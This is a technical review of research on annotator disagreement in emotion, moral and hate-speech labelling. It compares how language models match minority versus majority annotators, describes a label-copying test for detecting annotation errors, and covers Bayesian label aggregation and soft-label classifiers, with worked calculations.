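This explanation fits the moral labels better than the emotion labels. Chochlakis and colleagues scored emotions with Jaccard. In this one-label case, Jaccard rewards frequent labelling only if the model marks more than half of the comments. Negative correlations on the emotion data would need another explanation, unless the models assigned labels very often.

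### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Researchers could first check, without new model runs, whether labelling frequency alone explains the minority annotators' lead. They would shuffle each annotator's labels among the test comments many times, score the model against each shuffled version, and average the results. This average is the score that the annotator's labelling frequency would produce by chance, and the researchers would subtract it from the real score. If minority annotators still led, frequency would not be the whole explanation.

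A better experiment would use two annotators, one close to the aggregate and one far from it, and pairs of comments in which one annotator marked only the first comment as a matter of authority and the other marked only the second. The model would choose which comment is more about authority. Each annotator has marked exactly one comment in every pair, so an annotator who uses the label often would have no advantage, and a model whose judgments resemble neither annotator's should agree with each half the time. If such pairs are hard to find, it would mean that one annotator marks nearly everything the other does and more, so they differ mainly in their threshold for using the label.

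To test amplification, the researchers would ask the model the same questions after unrelated labels and again after real demonstrations from either the minority or the majority annotator. They would choose demonstrations in which both annotators used the label equally often. If the model moved further towards the minority annotator than towards the majority one, it would have learned more from the minority annotator's judgement, and label frequency could not explain the difference.

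The experiment would need far more annotators than the 2025 study had. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition in which systems predict individual annotators' answers, offers suitable data. In one of its datasets, 506 people judged 18,778 online exchanges for irony. Each exchange received about five judgements, so each person made about 186 on average, but the researchers would still have to find people who judged the same exchanges. When Ignatev and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples of an annotator's own answers from this dataset, its predictions were wrong 29% to 30% of the time. Always giving the most frequent answer was wrong 32% of the time, so a model can match individuals fairly often while learning little about them.

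### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full 2025 design on models from 2025 or 2026. The comparison by Trager and colleagues, which included models released in 2025, comes closest. But it shares a corpus and an author with the original study, so it is not an independent replication.

Other studies of recent models suggest that they agree more with the majority. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with three human coders, who were the researchers themselves. The models and coders labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a passage used moral rhetoric. On average, the models' agreement with the majority label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08 higher than their agreement with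 individual coders.

Nakamura and colleagues also report a result that shows how often the models agreed with a lone dissenter, although they did not present it this way. They compared each model with one of the three coders on texts where the other two disagreed. Because there were only two possible answers, that coder was always in the majority. The models agreed with the coder on about 66% of these texts in the seven studies with higher human agreement, and on about 65% in the other seven. When the coders split, the models therefore agreed with the majority about twice as often as with the dissenter.

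The 2025 correlations count against a general preference for minority judgements, but they don't contradict the hypothesis about aggregation. The same three people coded every text, so the majority label always came from the same panel. The models also received written rules instead of one person's examples, and the averages could hide unusually close agreement with one coder.

On moral questions, Machidon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of 500 items, which the researchers had chosen partly for their clarity. The models' reasons were less similar to the annotators'. When models and people chose the moral principles behind a judgement that an action was wrong, their choices had a Jaccard overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.42 between people. A model can therefore agree closely with an annotator's labels but have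 different moral reasons for them.

A model can also be far from the majority without being close to any dissenter. *AltRA-Test* (2026) measured how a panel's agreement changes when a model replaces one of its members. Agreement stayed the same or rose in 71 of 201 combinations of models and datasets. The model failed the test in the other 130, but that does not mean it agreed with a human minority.

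## A follow-up test: which labels does a model refuse to copy?

The 2025 correlations depend on how well a model predicts an annotator's labels. But a model may predict one label for a text when another would also be reasonable. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis and colleagues used a more lenient test. They put the annotator's label into the prompt and checked whether the model copied it.

The follow-up test is meant to find mistakes in subjective labels. The usual methods look for annotators who disagree with the rest, so they can remove an unusual but consistent point of view along with the errors. Because the new test doesn't compare annotators with one another, it can also show whether models accept some people's labels more readily than others'.

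### How the test works

The researchers call this set-up Label-in-a-Haystack. The prompt starts with an ordinary instruction, such as to choose none, one or several of eleven emotions. The first demonstration is the text being tested, with the label the researchers want to check. Other demonstrations follow, and then the same text appears again without a label. The instruction does not mention copying. The model could copy the label from the first demonstration, but it sometimes gives a different one.

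The method relies on the pull of a model's prior, which the same group had found in earlier work. One of their example texts is "But guess what? I'm sober". Suppose that a model that has seen no label for this text gives joy a probability of 0.60, optimism 0.20 and disgust 0.01, and that putting a label in the prompt multiplies its weight by ten. Optimism would then rise to 2.0 and beat joy, so the model would copy it. Disgust would rise only to 0.10, and the model would still answer "joy". In general, the model copies a label *y* for a text *x* if

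k · p(y | x) > p(y* | x)

where *y\** is the most probable other label and *k* is the boost from the prompt. The numbers are invented and the formula is a simplification, but they follow the researchers' explanation that only a label with a very low prior probability should fail.

When a model fails to copy a label, a researcher can discard the label or replace it with the model's answer. Chochlakis and colleagues also tried a simpler check, asking the model directly whether a label is reasonable. They define a label as reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept some reasoning that leads to it.

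### Four properties of a useful test

The researchers had no list of true errors to score the models against, so they looked for four properties that a good test should have:

- **Nonconformity:** the model fails to copy some of the dataset's labels, but only a small share.
- **Diversity:** the model copies different annotators' labels at similarly high rates.
- **Noise rejection:** the model copies a random label only about as often as such a label happens to be reasonable.
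- **Rectification:** after seeing a random label, the model gives an answer closer to the dataset's original label than to the random one.

The follow-up test used nearly the same models as the aggregation study, with three runs of 100 texts per setting. On a dataset of tweets labelled with eleven emotions, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B showed nonconformity, noise rejection and rectification. Smaller models tended to copy whatever the prompt contained, including random labels. On GoEmotions, only three combinations of model and prompt length clearly showed both nonconformity and noise rejection.

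The test worked worst on the moral corpus. GPT-3.5 Turbo met neither the noise nor the rectification criterion, and GPT-4o mini showed only a trend in the right direction. In some settings, models copied random labels more successfully than real ones. The researchers suspect empty labels were the reason, because many real comments have no moral concerns, while the random labels always contained at least one.

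The test may also become less useful as models change. GPT-4 Turbo did better on it than the newer GPT-4o mini, and the researchers suggest that developers have trained newer models to comply with the user even when the prompt conflicts with the model's own prediction. If a model copies every label it is given, the test can't identify which ones it finds implausible.

### Individual annotators and the aggregate

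To test diversity, Chochlakis and colleagues changed only the labels in the prompts, taking them from one annotator, from the aggregate or from a random draw. On both GoEmotions and the moral corpus, most models copied individual annotators' labels at similar, high rates, even though some annotators differed greatly, with a Jaccard similarity as low as 0.433 between them on GoEmotions. The models copied the aggregate labels noticeably less often than the individual annotators' labels.

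This different kind of measurement also supports the earlier finding that models do better with individuals than with aggregates. It doesn't show that models prefer minority annotators. If they did, the copying rate should rise as annotators get further from the aggregate, but the researchers report that the annotators clustered together.

The 0.433 figure doesn't identify a minority annotator either, because it compares two annotators with each other. In the abortion example, annotators A and B have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/3 but are equally close to the aggregate.

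However, equal copying rates don't rule out a preference for minority annotators. The test is lenient by design, so both labels the model would have chosen anyway and barely plausible ones can pass. A model could therefore be much closer to one annotator than to another and still copy nearly all the labels of both. Indiscriminate copying would also produce equal rates. The annotator comparison used 15 demonstrations, a number at which only Llama 3 70B had clearly shown nonconformity and noise rejection on GoEmotions. But the models copied individual annotators' labels more often than random ones, which suggests that they weren't copying everything.

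Empty labels may explain part of the aggregate's poor result. If models copy "none" less reliably than other labels, they will more often fail to copy the labels of anyone who uses "none" a lot. The aggregate is probably "none" more often than most individuals' labels, because labels with too few votes drop out. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison using only texts where both the annotator and the aggregate have at least one label.

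### Reclaimed slurs

Chochlakis and colleagues also tested diversity on a dataset where they knew why the labels differed. The dataset comes from *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024). Dorn and colleagues collected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and chose those that used LGBTQ+ slurs in ways that might not be derogatory. They turned these tweets into 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [SLUR] friendships are soooo important", and inserted eight different slurs.

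Six transgender or non-binary annotators then judged whether the resulting posts were harmful, with two annotators for each post. They judged each post once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to (an in-group author) and once assuming that the author did not (an out-group author). They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an out-group author.

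In the copying test, the prompt asked whether each text was harmful to the group it mentioned but gave no information about the author. The demonstrations used either only labels for in-group authors or only labels for out-group authors, so the model had to infer from them which kind of author to assume. The researchers kept only labels on which both annotators agreed and tested the models on 84 balanced examples. Without balancing, a model could have scored well on in-group labels by answering "no harm" every time.

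The models followed the out-group labels better. When the prompt used in-group labels, the more capable models could also treat reclaimed slurs as harmless, and they improved with more demonstrations, but results for in-group labels remained noticeably worse. The researchers urge "immense caution" in sensitive settings. On a single run of 84 examples, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

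The follow-up test shows that some models can pick up an unstated assumption about the speaker, more easily when the assumed speaker is an outsider. Dorn and colleagues had found a similar tendency in ordinary classification. When GPT-3.5 received no information about the author, the annotators considered only 18% of the posts it flagged harmful from an in-group author. Stating that the author was in-group and adding four worked examples raised this to 31%. The follow-up test does not compare a demographic minority's judgements with those of other people, because the same six annotators supplied both sets of labels.

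The 84 examples also don't show how models treat disagreement within a group, because the researchers had removed the posts on which the two annotators disagreed. Members of a group can disagree widely. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people label posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15 for a homophobic slur, 0.06 for a racist one and 0.21 for a sexist one. When they decided whether to report a post as hate speech, agreement was hardly higher if they were told to assume an in-group author (0.18) than an out-group author (0.15). Interviews suggested that personal history explained some of the differences. An in-group annotator can therefore hold a minority view within their own community.

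Low agreement also makes it hard to judge newer models on this task. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, in which the majority vote of five annotators counted as the correct answer. The best English system, which used Claude 4.5 Haiku, reached a macro F1 of only 0.64, but the English annotators' alpha was 0.16. In Italian, where alpha was 0.60, the best system that used only the posts reached 0.90. The Italian task was also easier because several slurs were almost always or almost never reclaimed. Adding users' profile texts lowered the score for more than half of the systems tested both with and without them.

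### Checking the corrections

To test whether the labels a model failed to copy were bad, Chochlakis et al. asked six colleagues, all male student researchers aged 20 to 28, whether the emotion labels were reasonable. When a model had not copied a label, the six also chose between the dataset's label and the model's replacement.

| Model and dataset | Copied labels judged reasonable | Uncopied labels judged reasonable | Model's replacement preferred |
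|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, tweets | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 41 of 56 |
| GPT-4o mini, tweets | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, GoEmotions | 28 of 37 | 6 of 23 | 25 of 26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, tweets | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Llama 3 70B, tweets | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 38 |

For GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, whether the model copied a label distinguished reasonable labels from unreasonable ones far better than chance. For the other two models, the difference was not statistically significant. The colleagues did not prefer the models' ordinary predictions to the dataset's labels (33 of 60 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28 of 60 for GPT-4 Turbo), so the copying test picked out cases where they were more likely to prefer a replacement.

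Even so, of the labels that GPT-4o mini failed to copy, the colleagues considered 31% reasonable on the tweets and 26% on GoEmotions. Automatic replacement would have overwritten them all. The true share could be higher, because six young men with similar backgrounds may not recognise why someone with a different life chose a label. The researchers did not ask the original annotators, and they report no such evaluation for moral labels.

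The corrections made little difference to a classifier trained on them. The researchers trained Demux, a small BERT-based model from their earlier work, on the original and on the corrected labels. Correcting the whole dataset changed its micro F1 from 0.652 to 0.653 on GoEmotions and from 0.689 to 0.692 on the tweets, about the size of the variation between runs. This included correcting the test labels, so the classifier's score depended partly on matching the language model. When the researchers corrected only the training labels and kept the human test labels, the scores fell to 0.642 and 0.680. They conclude that the method works best when annotators use it throughout a project. The drop would also occur if the corrections had moved the labels away from what people meant.

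### The risk of correcting sincere dissent

A label can fail the copying test because the annotator clicked the wrong button or because they sincerely hold a view that the model gives a low probability, and the test can't distinguish the two. It can therefore penalise annotators for disagreeing with the model, though not for disagreeing with other annotators. If the model's answers then replace the failed labels, any later measurement will overstate how well the model matches the annotator.

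Older quality checks carry a similar risk. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods for removing "spammers", people who label without doing the task properly, in *Balancing Quality and Variation* and found that the methods often removed genuine annotators who disagreed with others. In the two datasets, most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators this way. Label-in-a-Haystack would probably miss many of these spammers too, since a repeated answer can be plausible for most texts.

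Chochlakis and colleagues suggest showing a text to the annotator again later if its label fails the test, instead of always using the model's answer. The annotator can then confirm or correct the label.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had already used a review of the labels to separate errors from real disagreement. As in the data that Chew and colleagues analysed, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and later reviewed everyone's answers. They also explained each label they gave, and they reviewed the explanations without being shown who had written them. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation.

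The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own 1,933 explained labels, while at least two of the other three annotators approved 82.8%. Requiring approval from two colleagues would therefore have removed more labels than the annotators did. Colleagues could also be too generous. One annotator had said that a price of "5 or 6 cents" contradicted the claim that an item could cost as much as $5. Two colleagues approved this explanation, but the annotator later rejected it, presumably because the text gave only the lowest price. The figures might differ for moral or emotional judgements, where answers are harder to check.

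A second look protects dissent only if the annotator decides independently. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled passages from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. Without suggestions, the crowd's majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average. When the workers saw GPT-4's labels, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed.

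Researchers who return a text to its annotator should therefore hide the model's answer. They should also return some texts whose labels the model copied, so that annotators don't assume a returned text was mislabeled.

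## A Bayesian comparison on the same moral corpus

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report that language models identify moral content better than most human annotators. They estimated the correct label for each text and scored both models and people against it, rather than comparing the models with individuals or with a majority vote. One of their three datasets was the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which Chochlakis and colleagues had also used. The result is relevant here because models that resemble minority annotators might be expected to do badly against a panel's combined judgement.

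### Inferring a label from error rates

Their method is a version of the Dawid–Skene model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979. It assumes that every text has one true label, which nobody observes, and that every annotator has an error profile. For a yes-or-no label, the profile consists of two numbers: the share of true cases that the annotator catches, and the share of other texts that the annotator correctly leaves unmarked. The probability that text *i* has the true label *k* is then

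Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

where πₖ is how common the label is and θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator *j* gives the answer *yᵢⱼ* when the truth is *k*.

The result, which statisticians call a posterior probability, is a belief about the true label of a text. Chochlakis and colleagues instead use "posterior" to mean a language model's prediction after it is given an annotator's demonstrations.

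Suppose that authority applies to 30% of texts. Two cautious annotators each catch half of the true cases and are right about 90% of the other texts. A third annotator catches 90% and is right about 95% of the rest. On one comment, the cautious annotators answer no and the third answers yes:

- **Authority applies:** 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0675
- **Authority does not apply:** 0.70 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0284
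- **Probability that it applies:** 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.0284) ≈ 0.70

A majority vote would have produced the opposite label. The third annotator's "yes" outweighs the cautious annotators' "no" because they miss half of all true cases, which makes their "no" weak evidence, while the third annotator seldom marks a comment wrongly. If the third annotator had the same profile as the others, the probability would be only about 0.40.

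Nobody knows these profiles in advance, so a program estimates them from the same annotations by looking for the label frequencies and error profiles that best explain everyone's answers together. Skorski and Landowska also assumed that annotators are usually right, which amounts to an initial guess of 80% accuracy with about as much weight as two or three real labels.

### Results on three corpora

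The study covers more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 texts. Besides the Reddit comments, the texts include 33,686 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators and 54,867 passages from news articles labelled by 654 crowdworkers. Skorski and Landowska used five moral labels, with fairness in place of equality and proportionality.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025. The prompt told the model it was an expert in moral psychology and asked for a true-or-false answer on each label, but gave no examples. The results therefore concern how the models label without examples, and they can't confirm or contradict the finding that models gain more from a minority annotator's examples.

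The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases caught and the share of other texts correctly left unmarked. Random guessing scores 50%. Across three models, three corpora and five labels, the models scored at or above the 75th percentile of annotators in 38 of 45 combinations. On average, they missed 19.4% of true cases, compared with 52.7% for people, but they wrongly marked more of the other texts, 16.1% compared with 10.1%. A fourth model, GPT-5 mini, which the researchers list only for the news passages, ranked near the middle of the human annotators on three of the five labels.

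The Reddit results need a closer look because only six people labeled the corpus. Each model could therefore rank in one of seven places, and moving up one place raised its percentile by 14 points. The table converts the percentiles into places and averages the three models' error rates.

| Label | Place among 7: Claude, DeepSeek, Llama | Missed: models / people | Wrongly marked: models / people |
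|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1, 1, 1 | 8% / 42% | 13% / 5% |
| Fairness | 2, 5, 5 | 26% / 41% | 25% / 9% |
| Loyalty | 2, 2, 2 | 9% / 52% | 22% / 5% |
| Authority | 1, 2, 1 | 17% / 57% | 17% / 5% |
| Purity | 1, 1, 1 | 18% / 55% | 8% / 4% |

On this corpus, the models' rate of false alarms was about three times as high as people's, at 17% against 6%. Skorski and Landowska call the models' rate slightly higher than people's. The overall human average is higher than 6% mainly because crowdworkers wrongly marked about 15% of the news passages.

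Balanced accuracy gives little weight to each false alarm when a label is rare. Suppose authority truly applies to 100 of 1,000 Reddit comments. At the published rates, Claude would miss about 17 of them and wrongly mark 155 others, for about 171 errors. An average annotator would miss 57 and wrongly mark 48, for about 104 errors. Claude's balanced accuracy would still be much higher, at 83% against 69%. Claude would make fewer errors than the annotator only if authority applied to more than about 23% of comments, and by majority vote it applies to 6.5%.

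The models also ranked lower at judging whether a comment had any moral content. Claude came fourth of seven, and DeepSeek and Llama came last. Their false alarms may explain this, since one wrong label out of five is enough to make a neutral comment count as moral. If false alarms on the five labels were independent, models with average false alarm rates would put at least one wrong label on 61% of neutral comments, compared with 26% for people. In practice, false alarms probably tend to fall on the same comments, which would make both figures too high, but the models would still be at a disadvantage.

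Trager and colleagues also gave the human annotators an option that the models lacked, which was to mark "thin morality" when a comment made a moral judgement without a specific moral concern, as in "John is a good man". The majority chose this for 2,414 comments. A model that recognised such a judgement could express it only by choosing one of the five specific labels.

### The same model with the opposite result

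Earlier in 2025, the same two researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, which reported that language models systematically overlook moral content. On the Reddit corpus, Claude Sonnet 4 missed many of the true cases, ranging from 32% for care to 70% for purity.

The main difference was the definition of a true case. The earlier paper counted a label as correct if at least one annotator had chosen it. With three or more annotators per comment, this rule produces far more true cases than a majority vote does, and any single annotator would seem to miss many of them.

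The published scores also show how often Claude used each label. Dividing a model's recall by its precision gives the ratio of comments it marked to comments that at least one annotator marked. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the Reddit corpus, this ratio is 1.31 for loyalty, 1.23 for care, 1.03 for authority, 0.96 for fairness and 0.86 for purity. Claude therefore used the labels about as often as the whole panel did, but often on different comments. This is good evidence that Claude marks moral content more readily than an individual annotator, and it doesn't depend on the Dawid–Skene model.

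Models do this to different degrees. GPT-4o mini, which Chochlakis and colleagues also tested, had ratios of only 0.52 for fairness and 0.55 for loyalty. Claude's ratio for loyalty fell to 0.52 on the tweets. When the researchers added instructions meant to help models find more moral content, the share of neutral Reddit comments in which Claude found moral content rose from 37% to 63%.

### Can readiness explain both findings?

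The Bayesian result and the correlations that Chochlakis and colleagues found could both arise if models readily mark moral content, even though the two findings seem to conflict. Neither group tested this inference, but a small calculation shows that it is possible.

Suppose a label truly applies to 15% of comments. Two cautious annotators each catch 50% of these and wrongly mark 6% of the rest, roughly the human averages on the Reddit corpus. A third annotator and a language model each catch 85% and wrongly mark 17% of the rest, roughly the models' averages. Apart from these shared rates, the errors of all four are unrelated.

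| | F1 with the majority label | F1 with the model | Plain agreement with the model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cautious annotator | 0.65 | 0.36 | 75% | 72% |
| Ready annotator | 0.57 | 0.49 | 72% | 84% |

The minority annotator applies the label more readily than the other two, and the model's F1 score is higher with that annotator than with the two cautious ones. The model's balanced accuracy is 84%, higher than that of two of the three annotators. The same model produces both findings, although it resembles the minority annotator only in how readily it uses the label. Plain agreement, which equals the average Jaccard score when there is only one label, is higher with the cautious annotators.

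The calculation doesn't reproduce every finding. The model's F1 score with the majority label is 0.46, higher than with the cautious annotators, whereas Chochlakis and colleagues usually found the aggregate near the bottom. The calculation also doesn't cover emotion labels or gains from demonstrations. Some of the models in their study may have marked moral content less readily than Claude Sonnet 4 does.

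An example from Skorski and Landowska shows what readiness can look like. A Reddit commenter scolds someone for waiting a week without calling the police about a stolen cat. No human annotator found moral language in the comment. Claude marked care, fairness and authority, and cited the appeal to the police as its reason for marking authority. This resembles annotator 01's habit of marking authority when a text merely mentions an authority figure.

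Machidon and colleagues found a similar tendency on a different task. They asked people and models why an excuse for not doing something was acceptable or unacceptable. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators labeled it irrelevant and all the models labeled it morally wrong. Across all such items, the most common reason was irrelevance among people (38%) and that something was morally wrong among the leading models (57%).

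Skorski and Landowska argue that the additional moral content is real and that people miss it. They asked an independent expert to check posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. This suggests that many of the extra labels are defensible. But the check replaces the annotators' threshold for calling something moral with one expert's threshold, which may be low like the model's.

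The annotators' manual warned them against unfounded speculation about what an author meant, but the models' prompt had no such warning. Some of the labels that the annotators "missed" may therefore be ones that the manual discouraged.

### When dissent counts as error

The Dawid–Skene model can favor a dissenter's label, as in the authority example, but only by treating the other annotators as mistaken. *Beyond Consensus* explains that models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, not to ambiguity in the text. If two people sincerely disagree about whether a comment concerns authority, the model cannot represent both as right by their own standards.

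The model can also be nearly certain of one answer when annotators are persistently split. Suppose 100 people judge a text, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they divide 60 to 40, the odds in favour of the larger side are (0.7/0.3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one. That would be reasonable if the 40 had made independent mistakes. But if they hold a different view, there is no single right answer for those odds to describe. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings, so noise alone can't explain it.

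In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested the method on two datasets in which many people had judged whether content was safe. The method assigned a probability above 99% to one answer for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It estimated that annotators recognised truly unsafe content about 80% of the time but truly safe content only 50% to 61% of the time, hardly better than chance. Kohli interprets the low rate for safe content as legitimate disagreement that the method wrongly treats as incompetence. The test can't prove this interpretation because its standard was the full split of human opinion, and Kohli acknowledges that someone who believes each item has a single true answer would choose a different standard.

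Simulated data avoid this difficulty because the researchers know what each annotator believes. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) created 150 artificial annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and had some of them answer carelessly. They varied the share of items on which the two groups' true opinions differed. As that share grew, the Dawid–Skene model and similar methods continued to recover the larger group's opinions but became steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's. NUTMEG, which infers a separate true label for each group, recovered most of both groups' opinions.

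NUTMEG would be hard to apply to the Reddit corpus. The method requires knowing who belongs to which group, and six people are too few to divide into groups. It also assumes that everyone within a group agrees, so a lone dissenter would still count as careless.

### Scoring a model against its own answers

A second problem with the models' high ranks is that each model's own answers helped determine what counted as correct. Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the panel as one more annotator before they inferred the true labels.

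The effect is largest on comments where people disagree. For example, at the rates from the earlier calculation, a label applies to 15% of comments, and one cautious annotator marks a comment while two do not. Given these three answers, the probability that the label applies is 0.29. If the language model also marks the comment, the probability rises to 0.68, and the model is credited with finding a case that two people missed. If the model leaves it unmarked, the probability falls to 0.07, and the model again appears to be mostly right.

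Human annotators have the same advantage on the texts they labelled, but each of them labelled only part of a corpus, while the model labelled all of it. A language model supplied about 23% of the labels used in the estimate for the Reddit corpus and about 43% for the news passages, which had an average of only 1.3 human labels each. The three main models also had their highest rankings on the news passages, reaching at least the 75th percentile on every label.

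A fairer comparison would infer the true labels from people alone and, when scoring a person, leave out that person's own answers. Skorski and Landowska object that an earlier leave-one-out ranking was not statistically robust. This method would indeed leave many of the news passages with no human label to score a person against, but each Reddit comment would still have at least two.

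## Classifiers trained on hate speech labels

Most of the language models described so far worked from instructions or a few dozen examples, without any change to their parameters. Training a classifier adjusts its parameters to fit thousands of labels, so it may reproduce the annotators' majority vote more closely. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether classifiers do better on disputed posts when the training labels preserve the disagreement.

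Muhumuza and colleagues used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. The researchers take this as a sign that annotators draw the line in different places. That share is moderately higher than the third expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. In the other 57.4% of disputed test posts, at least one annotator considered the post normal.

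### Three ways to train on the same votes

The researchers trained three versions of BERT. Suppose two annotators called a post hateful and one called it offensive. The first model learned only that the post was hateful. The second learned from a soft label of 2/3 hateful and 1/3 offensive.

In the third model, a shared part processed the text and fed 106 outputs, one for each annotator who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The researchers trained each output only on its own annotator's labels. For a new post, they averaged the probabilities from all 106 outputs and took the label with the highest average.

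| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Match with the outvoted label | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Match with no annotator | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.148 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. The row for predictions that matched no annotator can be calculated from the two rows above it, because every disputed test post had two votes for one label and one for another. The last row gives the average probability that the model assigned to its wrong answers on posts disputed between hateful and offensive.

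Muhumuza and colleagues write that roughly 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority, but the share is 55% to 58% based on their accuracy figures. The 70% figure seems to include predictions that matched no annotator.

On disputed posts, all three models agreed with the majority almost twice as often as with the dissenter. Copying a randomly chosen panel member would give about the same ratio, since two of the three members hold the majority view. It would also match the majority label on every unanimous post and on 67% of disputed ones, a gap of 33 points. The models' gaps were smaller, at 22 to 28 points. Lower accuracy on disputed posts is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed, because the labels for those posts were decided by a two-to-one vote.

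### What soft labels change

Soft-label training hardly affected the second model's answers, and the method itself helps to explain why. Training reduces the distance between the annotators' shares, *q*, and the model's probabilities, *p*:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The distance is zero only when the two are equal. On the example post, a perfectly trained model would give "hateful" a probability of 2/3, so it would still answer "hateful".

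Soft labels lower confidence, because majority voting exaggerates agreement. If 70% of all annotators would call a certain kind of post hateful and the rest would call it offensive, most of a panel of three will call it hateful 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). A model therefore learns 78% from majority labels but 70% from soft labels. Confidence fell from 0.710 to 0.648, which is the direction this predicts.

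The same pattern appears in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026). Training on soft labels that included each emotion's intensity barely changed macro F1 (0.607, compared with 0.616 for ordinary labels) but brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the annotators' split.

Soft labels can change a model's answers when a label often gets one vote but seldom two. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) is about arguments that leave something unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these "none". The model trained with soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases in the test set, compared with 60.8% for the model trained without them. The two models also had different training objectives, so the preserved disagreement may not account for the whole gain.

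### Why averaging restores the majority

The third model kept annotators apart during training, but the final average brought them back together. For *K* outputs, the probability of a label *y* for a text *x* is

p(y | x) = (1/K) × Σₖ pₖ(y | x)

If 70 of 100 outputs assign 0.8 to "offensive" and 0.2 to "hateful", while the other 30 assign 0.1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.59 for "offensive" and 0.41 for "hateful". The model's label is therefore "offensive", even though 30 outputs had learned to predict "hateful" with high confidence.

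The average is also less confident than nearly all of the separate outputs. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the third model's lower confidence as better calibration. But a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, so checking calibration requires the model's confidence on correct answers as well as on errors.

Averaging may also have lowered accuracy on the middle category, offensive. On disputed posts with an offensive majority, accuracy fell from 0.454 in the first model to 0.245 in the third. The published figures imply that it rose from about 0.57 to 0.71 on disputed posts with a normal majority. If half the outputs give hateful, offensive and normal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other half give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the averages are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so offensive comes last even though it is the compromise between the other two. Another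 possible cause is a shortage of examples, since some outputs were trained on as few as 50 posts.

These results qualify a 2021 claim by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues that giving each annotator a separate output "likely preserves minority perspectives". Separate outputs can preserve those perspectives. On posts from Gab labelled by 18 annotators, the outputs reached an F1 score of 63.2 (out of 100) against the annotators' own labels. But that score combines all the annotators, so it could be high even if the model predicted the dissenters badly.

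Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues got a single answer by taking a majority vote over the model's separate predictions for each annotator, rather than averaging the probabilities. The result matched the human majority better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3.

Belay and colleagues grouped annotators who tended to agree and gave each group one output, which helps when some people have labelled few texts. They also took a majority vote at the end and scored it against the majority label, so their higher scores do not show that the classifier agreed more with dissenters.

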